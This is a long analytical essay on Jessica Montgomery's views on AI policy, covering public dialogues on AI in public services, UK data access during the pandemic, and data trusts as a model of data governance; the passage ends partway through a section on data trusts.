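# Jessica Montgomery's views on AI policy: public dialogue, data governance and AI in public services

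## Who Montgomery is and how she frames AI policy

Jessica Montgomery is Director of ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's mission on artificial intelligence (AI), which brings researchers together with councils, clinicians and other practitioners to build AI systems for problems the practitioners already have. Neil Lawrence, the university's DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, chairs it. Montgomery has written about AI policy since at least 2017, and her position has changed little. She argues that policy should start from what the public wants AI to do. To achieve this, she thinks researchers need access to data under rules that people trust, enough people need the right skills, and those who will use a system should help to build it.

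She came to the subject through policy work. Her ai@cam biography, which gives no dates, says she was a Senior Clerk at the House of Commons, where she advised MPs on procedure and managed inquiries for select committees, the cross-party groups that scrutinise government. By December 2017, when she wrote *Machine learning and AI for social good* (Montgomery, 2017), she was Senior Policy Adviser at the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. She still held that title in February 2019. At the Society she set up and led a programme on AI that included public dialogue: structured events in which members of the public learn about a subject from experts, discuss it and set out their hopes, concerns and conditions.

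By 2020 Montgomery was at Cambridge. MyData's *Jessica Montgomery*, a speaker page for that year's online conference, lists her as Executive Director of the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, which applies machine learning to scientific problems, and Director of the Data Trusts Initiative, which supports pilots of data trusts. These are legal trusts in which people pool their data rights and trustees exercise those rights for them. ai@cam's *Perspectives on progress in generative AI* (2023), a notice for a series of blog posts, dates ai@cam's launch to winter 2023, which fits the "three years ago" in its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Montgomery was ai@cam's Director by October 2024, and she signed the Accelerate Programme's annual report for 2025 as head of both the programme and ai@cam.

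### Whose views the record contains

Much of the writing that carries Montgomery's name records other people's views, as the writing of clerks and policy advisers often does, so the first thing to establish about any passage is whose view it expresses.

Montgomery's own views are clearest in posts she signed and in her directly quoted remarks. She shares responsibility for what her co-authored work says, but it doesn't show which ideas were hers. *Universities play a vital role in the future of AI*, an April 2025 opinion article by Lawrence and Montgomery, uses "we" throughout, and *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a 2024 policy brief by Montgomery, Lawrence and colleagues, has four authors.

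Institutional reports need more care to attribute, because different people may have written different parts. *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) describes a public dialogue that ai@cam commissioned from the three researchers' agency, Hopkins Van Mil. Lawrence and Montgomery signed the foreword, so the complaint there about a "persistent gap" between what AI can do and what the public gets from it is theirs. Later in the report, the researchers relay a demand for independent regulators from 40 members of the public.

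Montgomery's summaries of other people's talks and workshops are the easiest of her writings to misread, because hers is the only byline. In December 2018 she wrote a post for the Royal Society (2018) on a lecture by Ed Felten, a Princeton professor of computer science and public affairs, at NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference. She reports that Felten called on researchers to hold a two-way conversation with policymakers, take posts inside government, and work in institutions that reward them for doing so. Quoted without context, these proposals would pass for Montgomery's own because they fit her later work so well.

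Other passages in the same post are harder to attribute. According to one unattributed passage, stories about AI's future matter because they frame what policymakers read and hear, and a "well-founded, democratic discussion" would help bring the benefits safely and rapidly. Montgomery co-authored a report on the same theme, published that month, so the thought is probably hers, but this is a guess based on the resemblance.

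The same caution applies to *AI for society* (Montgomery, 2019), which gives key points from a workshop that the Royal Society held with the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. One point is that the lack of an agreed definition of "interpretability" (roughly, whether people can understand why a system produced a result) might be useful if it leads researchers to ask different groups what they need. Another is that democracy depends on courts, schools and hospitals as well as elections, so people should ask how AI could support those institutions. It is safer to credit the workshop with this second idea and to date Montgomery's own interest in public services from remarks she made in her own name.

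### From "good or bad" to "how will we use it?"

The Royal Society and a Foreign Office science network held a discussion about AI for social good alongside the 2017 NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS, which drew 8,000 researchers to Long Beach. In a post about the discussion that December, Montgomery replaced the question "is AI good or bad?" with "how will we use it?" She wrote that behind the headlines about AI saving the world or destroying jobs were questions about how, where and why society would use these technologies, and how to share the benefits.

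Asking how AI is used divides the subject into problems that people can work on. A diagnostic tool for a hospital and a traffic management system, for example, need different data, staff and safeguards. A minister who has only a verdict on AI as a whole can do little except promote it or hold it back.

Most of the post is about what has to be in place first, especially data. Public bodies hold a great deal of information about people and services, but institutional habits, administration and cost can keep researchers from accessing it. Researchers who do get access may find the data in outdated systems, organised to different standards, incompatible with other datasets or subject to different levels of protection. Montgomery wanted new frameworks for access and data management based on open standards.

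She also wanted teams that combine machine learning with knowledge of the field in question, which she saw as hard to assemble because funding structures and the pressure to publish can favour problems with "clean" solutions. She took the remaining conditions from the Royal Society's 2017 report on machine learning: skills at all levels, support for businesses, public engagement, and more research on privacy, fairness, interpretability and how people and machines work together.

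The list still holds, at least in ai@cam's own experience. At a showcase of its projects in May 2026, Gita Khalili Moghaddam, who works on imaging for brain tumour surgery, told the audience that the bottlenecks were data, fitting the tool into the workflow and surgeons' availability, not AI capability. ai@cam's *Innovation from the ground up* (2026) reports similar remarks in almost every presentation. ai@cam had supported these projects because they started from a practical problem, so they were always likely to run into practical obstacles.

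The 2017 framing may not be entirely Montgomery's own, despite her byline. The Royal Society's *Machine learning and AI for social good*, a note of the same meeting, draws the same contrast between judging AI and deciding how, where and why to use it, and whole sentences about data and incentives match hers. The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The note names no author and disclaims any consensus. Montgomery may have drafted both texts or picked up the framing at the meeting. It is still reasonable to call the framing hers because she kept using it.

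In October 2024 she applied it to another pair of opposites, innovation and regulation. Debates about AI policy are "often bluntly framed" as a conflict between the two, she wrote in ai@cam's *Using AI for public benefit* (2024). She contrasted this with the views of participants in the dialogue that Harris and colleagues wrote up, who saw benefits from AI in public services and also wanted guardrails. Most of the post reports what the participants said. She stated her own position more plainly two days later, in ai@cam's *A future vision for AI* (2024): "We need new ways of centring social interests and needs" in both policy and technology development.

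The participants asked for regulators with real powers over transparency, security, bias and privacy, and many also wanted front-line services to have room to experiment. These aims are in tension, because a council that has to satisfy a regulator before each trial will probably run fewer trials. Montgomery's post does not discuss how much delay would be acceptable in return for more protection. It shows that many participants were not simply for or against regulation.

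Another weakness of the 2017 wording is that "how will we use it?" assumes AI will be used. Her more recent version leaves room to decide against using it. Commenting on a dialogue with Cambridgeshire residents in ai@cam's *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026), she observed that people "start by asking what problem it is trying to solve" and want to know whether AI is the right tool for the job, which it sometimes won't be. She was describing the residents' attitude, but the description also fits her own attitude since 2017.

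### Practical and speculative risks

In her texts, Montgomery draws attention to how AI is used and in what context. There is only weak evidence that she thinks talk of AI catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does, and some of that evidence comes from other people.

*Connecting AI to public benefit* is a University of Cambridge feature from March 2025 about Montgomery and Lawrence. In it, Lawrence dismisses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could outperform humans at every task, as "AGI vaporware". The feature's writer says that a "speculative future" distracts attention from immediate uses. Montgomery's quotations are about public services. She says that experts cannot hand down a single solution for everyone, and that the work has to begin with the problems that public servants and the people they serve are facing.

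The closest she comes is in the Royal Society's report on stories about AI, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that ran the project with the Society, names her as one of seven authors. The report came out on 11 December 2018, alongside the Royal Society's news item *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018). Montgomery and her co-authors warned that "false fears may misdirect public debate". Too much attention to implausible robots could overshadow existing problems, such as fragile digital infrastructure, biased or inaccurate automated decisions and the loss of privacy. Governments might also waste time regulating things that would never need regulation.

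But in a case study of nuclear power, they also reported that some workshop participants thought public alarm had helped build safety into the industry's culture, and they concluded that extreme fear can get safety considered early. The text condenses four workshops with more than 150 experts, so nobody can attribute a particular line to Montgomery.

The warning about distraction holds only if the fears are false, or at least remote. In 2018 the seven authors thought human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all. Less than five years later, the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), written by a group of government advisers, described a "gearshift in AI capabilities" resulting from foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that developers can adapt to many tasks. If the 2018 timescale was too long, some of the fears the seven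 set aside were early rather than wrong.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the organisation AlgorithmWatch, explicitly take a position that people might ascribe to Montgomery. They argue that superintelligence and AGI receive outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance, though they add that they take long-term risks seriously. Montgomery has made no known comparable statement, nor any known remark on catastrophic risk or on people losing control of AI systems. This absence doesn't show that she opposes work on those risks. ai@cam's 2023 series, timed for the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, included an article by the researcher David Krueger on the need for better tools to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. The organisation was therefore willing to publish on the subject, but the article isn't evidence of her own view.

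The Royal Society's note of the 2017 meeting includes two paragraphs on AI safety that Montgomery left out of her post. They concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, so it can do damage while it is still learning. The omission is very weak evidence of her priorities, but the example shows a limit of asking "how will we use it?", because nobody chose that damage as a use.

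The serious objection to a policy built around present uses is that it can catch a badly chosen tool and still miss a dangerous model, since many of the decisions that make a model dangerous happen earlier, at the company that trains it. In the Cambridgeshire dialogue, as ai@cam reported in July 2026, residents judged six projects on issues such as planning, housing, fly-tipping and social care by the public value each could create. That is a sensible test of a planning tool, but it would not reveal whether the underlying model could help someone mount a cyberattack. National policy may have a similar gap. An article carried by Global Government Forum criticises the UK government for slowing down on safeguards for frontier AI, the most capable models, while concentrating on AI adoption.

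Parts of Montgomery's position could help here. Lawrence and Montgomery blamed two British IT failures, the Post Office's Horizon system and the NHS's Lorenzo, partly on a lack of feedback channels that would have exposed problems early and on rigid rollouts that left no room to adjust after real-world testing. However capable a model is, it would help to have staff who can report strange behaviour and managers who can act on their reports. This feedback works when the first failures are visible and small enough to fix, but somebody has to test the model before release to catch sudden or concealed failures.

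In a 2023 briefing, the AI Council asked for a national "proving ground" to examine what foundation models can and cannot do before deployment. The briefing appears in a list of publications related to Montgomery's work, but its cover note credits a subgroup of five, led by Lawrence, that does not include her, so the proposal can't safely be attributed to her. In her October 2024 post, she reports the participants' call for strong, independent oversight and accepts that institutions now have to respond. A strong, independent regulator could examine frontier models as well as software used by local councils, provided it had authority over the developers and a way to test for dangerous abilities. Her signed posts of 2017 and 2024 don't discuss either requirement.

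## Public dialogue as evidence for AI policy

Montgomery argues that policy should start from what the public wants, and her preferred way of finding this out is public dialogue. Most people have had little reason to think about how a council or hospital should use AI, so they give superficial answers if asked without preparation. Public dialogue is meant to avoid this. Her views draw particularly on three dialogues: one that the Royal Society published in 2017 and two that ai@cam commissioned, in September 2024 and from November 2025 to May 2026.

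### How a dialogue works

The 2024 dialogue is the easiest to follow because each group met for only a day. The agency, Hopkins Van Mil, began by having a specialist firm recruit people who broadly matched the UK population in age, gender, income, ethnicity and social grade, and who differed in how much they knew about AI and how hopeful they were about it. Everyone received £180, which helps to bring in people who can't give up a day unpaid. Harris and colleagues counted 21 participants in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge.

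Before the workshop, participants watched a short film about AI and videos in which specialists from four universities introduced their research. At the workshop, the specialists sat with groups of participants to explain how public services use or could use AI, and to answer questions.

Participants discussed real problems in groups of seven or eight. Each group took one area of government policy, such as health or policing, and read a list of its current problems, including missed NHS waiting-time targets or probation staff with more than 70 cases each. Each participant picked one or two, and the group discussed whether AI could help. After lunch they did the same for another area, and they spent the last hour on what would have to happen for AI to benefit the public.

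Hopkins Van Mil recorded and transcribed the discussions. The facilitators read the transcripts and met twice to compare their findings. Nobody voted on the conclusions, so the results refer to "many participants" or "some participants", and readers have to trust the analysts' judgement of what mattered. Whoever commissioned the dialogue decides what to do next.

An opinion poll asks many more people far fewer questions than a public dialogue does, and tells them almost nothing first. The Royal Society paid for both, so Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) allows a direct comparison. For the poll, Ipsos MORI interviewed 978 people at home in January and February 2016. Only 9% had heard of machine learning, in which a computer learns patterns from data instead of following fixed instructions, and a quarter of that 9% knew only the name. After interviewers read out a definition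 and some examples, 29% said the benefits were bigger than the risks, 29% said the risks were bigger, and 36% said they were equal.

The poll better shows how many people hold an opinion, because Ipsos MORI weighted the answers to match the population. But most respondents had only just learned the term, and an even split among them is of little use to a minister. Dialogue is better at showing why people object to something and what would reassure them. It can't show how common the objection is, and Ipsos MORI warned readers to treat any proportions in its dialogue findings as indicative.

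### Context and the "co-pilot"

Recruiters for the Royal Society's dialogue approached people in the street, with quotas for age, ethnicity and social background. In March 2016, 28 people met in London and 27 in Birmingham, each group for a Friday evening and a Saturday. Ten people in Oxford, chosen because they were comfortable with technology, and eight in Huddersfield, who tended to rely heavily on public services, met for an evening each. The four groups had 73 people in total, and an online community of 244 people continued the discussion over three months.

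The groups discussed uses of machine learning in eight fields, with examples from cancer screening to computer-written poetry. They showed little interest in how the algorithms worked and much more in who would use them and why. Ipsos MORI identified five tests that participants applied:

- what the people using the technology intended
- who would benefit
- whether the task needed machine learning at all
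- whether it would cost people valuable human contact
- how serious the consequences would be if a machine decided alone

Participants' support for algorithms varied even within a single industry. In banking, they all supported algorithms that spot fraud, but they were much more hesitant about algorithms that would warn customers about their own spending.

In a Guardian article in 2017, Montgomery and her Royal Society colleague Claire Craig concluded that context decides whether people find a use of machine learning acceptable. The survey supports them. Ipsos MORI asked about eight applications and got very different answers:

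| Application | Benefits bigger | Risks bigger |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition on CCTV to catch criminals | 60% | 16% |
| Speech recognition and answering questions | 55% | 13% |
| Analysing medical records to help diagnosis | 40% | 30% |
| Robots that help at home, for example with older people | 38% | 28% |
| Driverless vehicles | 27% | 45% |
| Adverts based on web browsing | 24% | 29% |
| Military robots that make their own decisions | 22% | 47% |
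| Investing in the stock market | 17% | 41% |

A poll alone could therefore have established that context matters. The dialogue added the five tests, which a policymaker can apply to a use that neither exercise covered. The two methods may also produce different results. Facial recognition did best in the 2016 poll, while participants in the 2024 dialogue worried about police surveillance that relied on biased data. These results are eight years apart and come from different methods, so nobody can tell whether time or method explains the difference.

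Views on regulation also look firmer in 2024. The 2016 groups found the subject hard to discuss and reached no consensus, while the 2024 groups called for strong regulators. Part of the change may be due to the agenda, because the 2024 workshops reserved their last hour for safeguards.

In her October 2024 post for ai@cam, Montgomery put another message first, that AI should be "a co-pilot, not a replacement". Participants often used the word "co-pilot", meaning that software could look for signs of cancer in a scan or help select police recruits, while a person weighed the result and took responsibility for the decision. She reported that participants also wanted independent oversight and a say for front-line staff and service users.

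The term "co-pilot" doesn't specify how much the human does. Someone who approves hundreds of results an hour is technically involved but can't be judging many of them. In a small experiment within the 2016 survey, Ipsos MORI asked half the sample to imagine a computer that invests their retirement savings automatically, and the other half to imagine one that sends its choice to an adviser for approval. Adding the adviser raised the share who felt comfortable from 24% to 34%, but 62% still felt uncomfortable.

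Residents in the Cambridgeshire dialogue of 2025–26 were more specific about the human's role. They wanted staff to have the time, training and permission to challenge the software's recommendations, according to ai@cam's *What Local Government Needs from AI* (2025).

### "What problem is it trying to solve?"

The Cambridgeshire dialogue was larger and longer than the one in 2024. According to ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026), 95 residents took part online over five days in November 2025. They watched briefing videos, sent in questions about AI, and responded to five invented cases, including one about identifying people at risk of homelessness. Two days later, 29 of them met in Cambridge to work out principles.

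Twenty-six participants returned in May 2026 to examine six projects from the AI for Local Government Accelerator, an ai@cam programme that funds Cambridge researchers and councils to build trial AI systems together. Twenty-three had attended the November workshop, and Hopkins Van Mil added three from the online group to include more people on lower incomes or with experience of social housing. ai@cam announced the results as the work of "almost 100 residents", which is the number who took part in the first phase, but only about a quarter of them examined the projects.

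The clearest limit the residents set was that AI should not make final decisions that directly affect people's lives. They also wanted a named person responsible for each system, public information about where councils use AI, data storage in the UK, and a plan for when a system fails. Some suggested a binding charter that an incoming political party couldn't alter.

The 2026 participants' views on oversight complicate the lesson from 2024. Some wanted an independent regulator with "teeth", but participants also distrusted existing regulators such as Ofwat (water) and Ofgem (energy) and thought them ineffective. Many therefore wanted committees that included members of the public. If the government only created another regulator, it would meet the wishes of the 2024 participants better than those of the 2026 participants.

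Montgomery remarked that people start with the problem AI is meant to solve, and concluded that the conversation is moving from technology to "the public value it creates". The residents' questions support her conclusion. But some residents still questioned whether councils should use AI, although the announcement that carried her remarks went further than she did and stated that people are "no longer asking whether local government should use AI". One asked for a way to say "I don't want any part of it", and several thought councils might do better to improve their existing IT or change staff roles. ai@cam had commissioned the dialogue partly to help it choose AI projects, so it designed the dialogue on the assumption that councils would use AI for something.

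### Fly-tipping, from question to design

The project on fly-tipping, the illegal dumping of waste, is a good test of what a dialogue can change. Bin lorries already carry cameras. The researchers want software to find dumped waste in the footage, blur faces and number plates, and record the place and time, so that council staff can check the result and arrange for the waste to be cleared.

One of the invented cases in November, about bin lorries that detect potholes, was very popular. ai@cam then built the residents' principles into its call for proposals. Under its guidance for applicants, *Local Government AI Accelerator*, reviewers were to consider whether a project matched public expectations on human oversight, transparency and accessibility, and applicants had to explain how their project aligned with the concerns residents had raised. This is the best evidence that the dialogue influenced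 anything, because ai@cam set the requirement before it chose the projects.

In May the residents questioned the researchers directly. They liked the cameras ("I'm obsessed with the bin lorries", one said), but many doubted that reporting caused the delays, since somebody still has to clear the waste and the council might lack the money. Others pointed out that people dump rubbish on rural land where bin lorries don't go. Software might mistake a sofa left out for the neighbours for fly-tipping and discourage a habit that people valued. One participant worried about who would see footage of women escaping domestic violence.

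Participants also proposed simpler remedies. Refuse collectors could log the waste themselves with the existing cameras, which would avoid some of the difficulties with AI. The council could also lower its charge for collecting bulky items, which one participant put at £40.

It is hard to find anything that changed as a result. The project lead suggested using satellite images to cover rural areas in future, and some residents liked that. South Cambridgeshire District Council, a project partner, describes safeguards that include collecting less data and anonymising it, and says the system could later detect potholes. All of this fits what residents wanted, but that doesn't show that they caused it. The staff check was planned before the May workshop, because it appears in ai@cam's April announcement, *Cambridge launches AI Accelerator to help local government deploy AI* (2026).

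Lawrence and Montgomery wrote in the foreword to the July report that the projects were "stronger because of their contribution". The report lists the residents' recommendations on fly-tipping but no changes the team made in response. The projects were at an early stage and had up to a year to run, so changes could still follow. If each team published a reply to each recommendation, outsiders could check whether the recommendations had affected the projects.

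The residents' best question was whether faster reports would lead to faster clearance. The researchers can't ensure that they would. They can improve the detector, but the council decides how many people it employs to pick up rubbish and what it charges to collect a sofa.

### How much the findings can bear

Forty people in two cities, or 26 in one county, can't represent the country, though similar results elsewhere partly make up for this. In their December 2024 brief, Montgomery and colleagues drew together almost a decade of evidence, including dialogues on road technology, biometrics, location data and digital identity. They found recurring concerns about privacy, jobs, the loss of human judgement, control over one's own life, and a lack of transparency. People also repeatedly asked who benefits. Because different organisations convened these exercises, the agreement between them is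 stronger evidence than any single exercise.

Their synthesis cites polls alongside dialogues, which blurs the line between the two methods. Its only source for the statement that people have little trust in the private sector to work in the public interest, for example, is a report by the consultancy Milltown Partners and the law firm Clifford Chance. Broad agreement also doesn't settle trade-offs. Nearly everyone wants both privacy and joined-up services, but a council has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

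The agenda also affects what people say. In Liverpool in 2024, the organisers asked participants to type in one concern about AI at the start of the day and again at the end. Eight of the 26 morning entries were about job losses, compared with two of the 23 afternoon entries. Nobody had shown that the jobs were safe, and Harris and colleagues attributed the shift to the focus on public services and their overstretched staff. In the Cambridgeshire dialogue, every group again raised concerns about jobs, especially entry-level work for young people.

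A more awkward problem is that ai@cam commissioned the Cambridgeshire dialogue, supplied much of the briefing, chose the projects and funded them with money from the housing ministry. Montgomery and Lawrence appeared in the introductory videos. Jennifer Schooling of Anglia Ruskin University gave the November workshop an outside view of the pros and cons, but by April she was collaborating on one of the six funded projects. In May, the people building the projects presented them. Participants praised the university for its independence from government and business, a finding that reflects well on the university that published it.

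None of this proves that the results are biased. Hopkins Van Mil wrote the report, and it includes plenty of criticism that a funder wouldn't welcome. One participant said a tool to help people bid for social housing would not make "a blind bit of difference" to how long they waited. Another, discussing software to predict which homes need repairs, said the council already knew their windows were in a terrible state and had done nothing. Still, an independent critic at the May workshop would have made the favourable verdicts more convincing.

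ai@cam's *Building AI for public services like public infrastructure* (2026) reports that participants' assessments of AI changed once they could see the design choices behind a system. Many had arrived thinking of AI as ChatGPT, which they associated with invented facts and heavy use of energy and water. They were then shown MAPLE, which finds the maps in planning applications, some of them hand-drawn, and aligns them with official maps. They were surprised to learn that MAPLE is a small system built for one task, needs little energy and is less likely to make things up.

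Most of that shift seems to have come from people correcting a factual mistake, which a briefing should help them do, but some of it rested on promises. The researchers aimed to cut the time staff spend on each map by at least 75%, and participants were reassured to hear that staff and software together could be more accurate than staff alone. The project was at such an early stage that these were only forecasts, made by people with a stake in the outcome. If the forecasts prove wrong, the approval based on them should no longer count.

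The approval also came from people who had heard the explanation. Other residents will hear that the council is using AI on planning applications and may think of ChatGPT, as the participants did. A council can learn from a dialogue what its residents would probably accept if they knew more, but it still has to give them that information.

### A route into decisions

Montgomery and colleagues wrote that public dialogues had produced valuable insights but had less impact than they might have because no lasting mechanism connected them to AI research or policymaking. Dialogues are expensive to run and rarely fit the timetable of a research project, and it is hard to turn what people say into action. In the brief, they suggested citizens' assemblies, in which residents deliberate over an extended period, as a possible forum, but said these too would need a way to reach researchers and policymakers.

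The 2025–26 design deals with part of this. The findings arrived in time to shape the call for proposals, and ai@cam turned them into questions for applicants, such as what happens if the system fails and how it will work for digitally excluded residents. Most of the November workshop group came back six months later to see how their principles had been used. One participant had read the summary, saw that the organisers had listened, and called it "a breath of fresh air".

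It was still much more limited than a standing assembly. Residents influenced the criteria, but ai@cam chose the projects, and the choice didn't always follow residents' priorities. Many said fly-tipping wasn't a major issue for them. They wanted more work on everyday frustrations, such as council websites and the difficulty of reaching a person. But they also wanted councils to start with low-risk uses, and sorting maps is safer than answering calls from people in trouble.

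The dialogue has a weaker link to policy than to research. ai@cam could put residents' principles into its funding rules because it wrote those rules. Councils or Parliament would have to adopt a charter for AI in local government, and the dialogue did not oblige either to reply.

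## Access to data and the case for data trusts

Councils and hospitals may know what people want from AI but lack the usable data to build it. In 2017, Montgomery described the obstacles, including outdated systems and incompatible standards. The COVID-19 pandemic then showed how much they could matter in an emergency.

### What the pandemic exposed

In 2020 the Royal Society convened DELVE (Data Evaluation and Learning for Viral Epidemics), a group of researchers from fields such as public health, economics and machine learning, to answer policy questions about the pandemic. That April the group listed the datasets it wanted. Two of them, card payments and the movement of mobile phones between masts, proved hard to get. Both were happenstance data, a by-product of everyday activity that was not collected for the policy purpose it later serves.

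DELVE's *Data Readiness* (2020) explains that the group wanted phone data to help estimate R, the average number of people each infected person infects, for small areas. The estimate is unreliable when an area has few cases. Analysts can improve it by accounting for infections in a neighbouring area, but they need to know how many people travel between the two. Researchers struggled to obtain this information from British phone companies. In Spain, the three main operators and the national statistics office published daily flows of people between more than 3,000 districts, using location data from over 80% of the country's phones. Anyone could use the figures without registering. They helped Spanish authorities decide which areas to confine, since closing off an area that few people leave does little to slow an epidemic.

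Access to payments data differed just as sharply. France's bank card network gave analysts access to nearly five billion transactions from about 70 million cards, while British researchers had samples of around 15,000 users of financial apps and 90 companies. The French project complied with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applied in the UK, so privacy law can't explain the difference. DELVE found that the partnerships that started quickly had often grown out of relationships from before the pandemic. The Royal Society's *UK response to pandemic hampered by poor data practices* (2020) summarised the group's conclusion that the UK was "well behind other countries" in using data to follow the spread and economic impact of the virus in real time.

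Even published figures could be hard to use. Germany released deaths by age and sex in a file that analysts could load directly into their software. Spain, which was far ahead on phone data, published the same information in PDF tables whose layout kept changing. Portugal published only charts, so someone had to read the numbers off by hand.

The DELVE report carries only the group's name, but Montgomery and Lawrence took up its recommendations in a chapter for a collection edited by Cohen and Doubleday (2021), *Future directions for citizen science and public policy*. They named three areas for action: getting data into usable condition, building long-term partnerships to share it, and giving organisations reasons to share it responsibly. DELVE's immediate proposals were more specific:

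- The government should update the legal remit of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), so that it could obtain happenstance data and turn it into national and local statistics.
- The ONS and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, should create a standard qualification for researchers, a "data driving licence", with the necessary ethical and legal training built in.
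- The government should fund "pathfinder" projects in which companies, academics and civil servants work on one policy question, such as how many people travel between regions each day, and leave behind expertise for the next project.

A driving licence is a good comparison because it certifies that someone can drive but doesn't control where they go. Likewise, a qualified analyst could use phone records to decide where to put vaccination centres or to find out who attended a protest. Montgomery and Lawrence recognised this gap. They thought DELVE's proposals would help with access in the near term, but that keeping data use in line with what citizens want would require institutions that could negotiate on their behalf.

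### Why consent is not enough

Companies commonly ask people for consent to use their personal data. Montgomery and Lawrence argue that this assumes people have the time to study the terms and the power to change them, and that most have neither. Refusing is also hard when so many ordinary activities depend on digital services. One person's choice can also affect others. For example, someone who sends a saliva sample to a DNA testing company reveals information about siblings who never agreed to share it.

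People also can't foresee what a company will learn by combining their data with other datasets. At a seminar reported in Ward and Cohen's *Data governance for the 21st century* (2021), Lawrence gave the example of a search engine that profiles a user and shows them one job advert instead of another. Much existing law focuses on single decisions with obviously serious consequences, such as refusing someone a loan. A single advert wouldn't have such consequences, but years of them might influence someone's career.

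This is a strong case against relying on consent alone, but a weaker one for a new kind of institution, because Parliament could ban the worst uses of data, which would protect people who never read the terms. Montgomery and Lawrence present their proposal as an addition to regulation. Their best reason for adding it is that public dialogues have found no single view of acceptable data use. A ban applies to everyone, whereas people who disagree about, say, sharing health records with drug companies could join institutions with different policies.

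### How a data trust would work

Sylvie Delacroix, who works on law and ethics, and Lawrence published an article on "bottom-up" data trusts in 2019. Montgomery soon joined them in arguing for data trusts. In *Democratising the Digital Revolution* (2020), Delacroix, Pineau and Montgomery presented trusts as a way to use the power that comes from aggregating data.

A data trust relies on rights that people already have. Under the GDPR, they can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them, have data erased in some circumstances, or take it to another provider. People who want similar things from their data write their purposes into the terms of a trust and place their rights in it. Trustees then exercise those rights for all the members. A company can ignore one customer who dislikes its terms, but it has more reason to negotiate with a trustee who represents 100,000 customers.

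The trustees owe the members a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with undivided loyalty in their interest. If members suspect a trustee of breaking it, they can go to court. According to Delacroix, the trustee would then have the burden of proving loyalty. The court could also replace the trustee. The data can stay where it is because, as she told the seminar, trusts work by "centralising rights, not the data itself".

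Montgomery and her co-authors compare data trusts with the land societies of the 19th century. When only landowners could vote, people without land pooled their money, bought an estate and divided it into plots, so that each member qualified. The comparison works for pooling, but each member of a land society gained their own vote, while members of a data trust let a trustee use their rights for them. They therefore depend heavily on the trustee's loyalty.

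In a March 2021 article for IFC Review, a finance publication, Montgomery and Delacroix described a hypothetical bank that wants to offer new services based on its customers' data and to show that it takes its ethical responsibilities seriously. The bank sponsors a trust for its customers, which must be independent of the bank both legally and in practice. The trustee then negotiates the terms on which the bank can collect data it would normally have taken directly.

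Suppose the bank wants to study card payments to design a savings product. The trustee might agree, on condition that the bank deletes the analysis after a year and sells nothing to advertisers. If the bank later wanted to sell to advertisers, it would have to negotiate with the trustee again. The trustee could also seek similar terms from other companies, such as supermarkets. Some customers might join the trust to get better banking services, and others to change how the bank uses their data.

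The trustee's power would have limits. A bank has to keep some transaction records to run accounts and comply with the law, so the trustee could not threaten to have everything erased. The sponsorship is a bigger worry. A bank that pays for a trust can stop paying if the trustee drives too hard a bargain, and a trustee who knows this may hold back without being told to. Montgomery and Delacroix were right to insist that trustees actually be free of conflicts of interest as well as legally independent, but customers could rely on that only if the sponsor committed the money in advance and had no power to withdraw it.

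### Trusts, contracts and cooperatives

Montgomery doesn't claim that trusts suit every purpose. She and Delacroix wrote that the right structure depends on who is taking part, what they want and what kind of data they have. The main alternatives differ in who makes the decisions and what protects the people concerned:

| Structure | Who decides how data is used | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Each person accepts or refuses terms, which the company has usually written | The terms of the contract |
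| Cooperative | The members, who control the organisation | Members' control and the cooperative's own rules |
| Data trust | Trustees, within the purposes of the trust | A fiduciary duty that courts enforce |

A contract can work well between two organisations with lawyers, but it is slower for a researcher who has to negotiate separately for several kinds of data. Delacroix and Montgomery (2021) suggested in *From Research Data Ethics Principles to Practice* that data trusts could streamline this process while giving research participants a say in how others use their data.

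The choice between a cooperative and a trust is closer. Members of a cooperative keep control but must monitor the people running it. A trust relieves them of some of that work but gives them less direct control. Montgomery wanted both advantages, and told the seminar that trusts would need to build participation into their decision-making. That could put a trustee in a difficult position if members voted for something the trustee thought would harm them. One solution is in Delaware law, which lets the founders of a trust set up a company, owned by the beneficiaries, that can direct the trustees.

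### From theory to practice

In June 2021 Montgomery and Lawrence acknowledged that data trusts had "yet to be successfully developed in practice". They looked for lessons in organisations that resembled trusts or used the name.

Their encouraging example was Driver's Seat, a cooperative owned by ride-hailing and delivery drivers. A driver sees only their own jobs, while the app company sees everyone's. By pooling data on working patterns and earnings, members could learn which work paid best and use the results to push for better conditions. The cooperative also sold information about traffic patterns to local government. This is good evidence that pooling data can help people who have little power individually, but none of these benefits depended on trustees, fiduciary duty or a court. The example may even count against trusts, since drivers got the benefits from a structure that already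 existed.

Montgomery and Lawrence used a project by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, as a cautionary example. The company proposed an "urban data trust" for a waterfront development in Toronto, where equipment across the site would collect data. It planned to remove identifying details at source and have an independent public authority manage the data. Montgomery and Lawrence objected that the proposal's terms didn't address citizens' concerns about surveillance, consent and accountability. The company had also worked in the wrong order, deciding to collect the data and then designing a body to look after it, without anyone having pooled their rights. Montgomery and Lawrence blamed the project's failure on this neglect of citizens, but a large property development can collapse for many reasons, so their criticism of the design is more persuasive than their explanation of the failure.

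The Data Trusts Initiative, which Montgomery directed, set out to move from theory to practice with a donation from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. In March 2021 she hoped it could support pilot projects like Driver's Seat and the PLACE Trust, which maintains mapping data for communities that need it. By December 2024 she was more measured about "data intermediaries", the wider group of organisations that includes data trusts. She and her colleagues listed them as one approach to widening access, alongside shared principles for research data and artificial data that stands in for sensitive records. They wrote that all of these had taught people something about what works, but "None provided a silver bullet."

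### Would anyone join, and who would pay?

The Data Trusts Initiative (2021) was open about the difficulties in a working paper that raises most of the questions a sceptic would. The paper summarises a workshop the initiative held in January 2021, whose participants did not necessarily agree.

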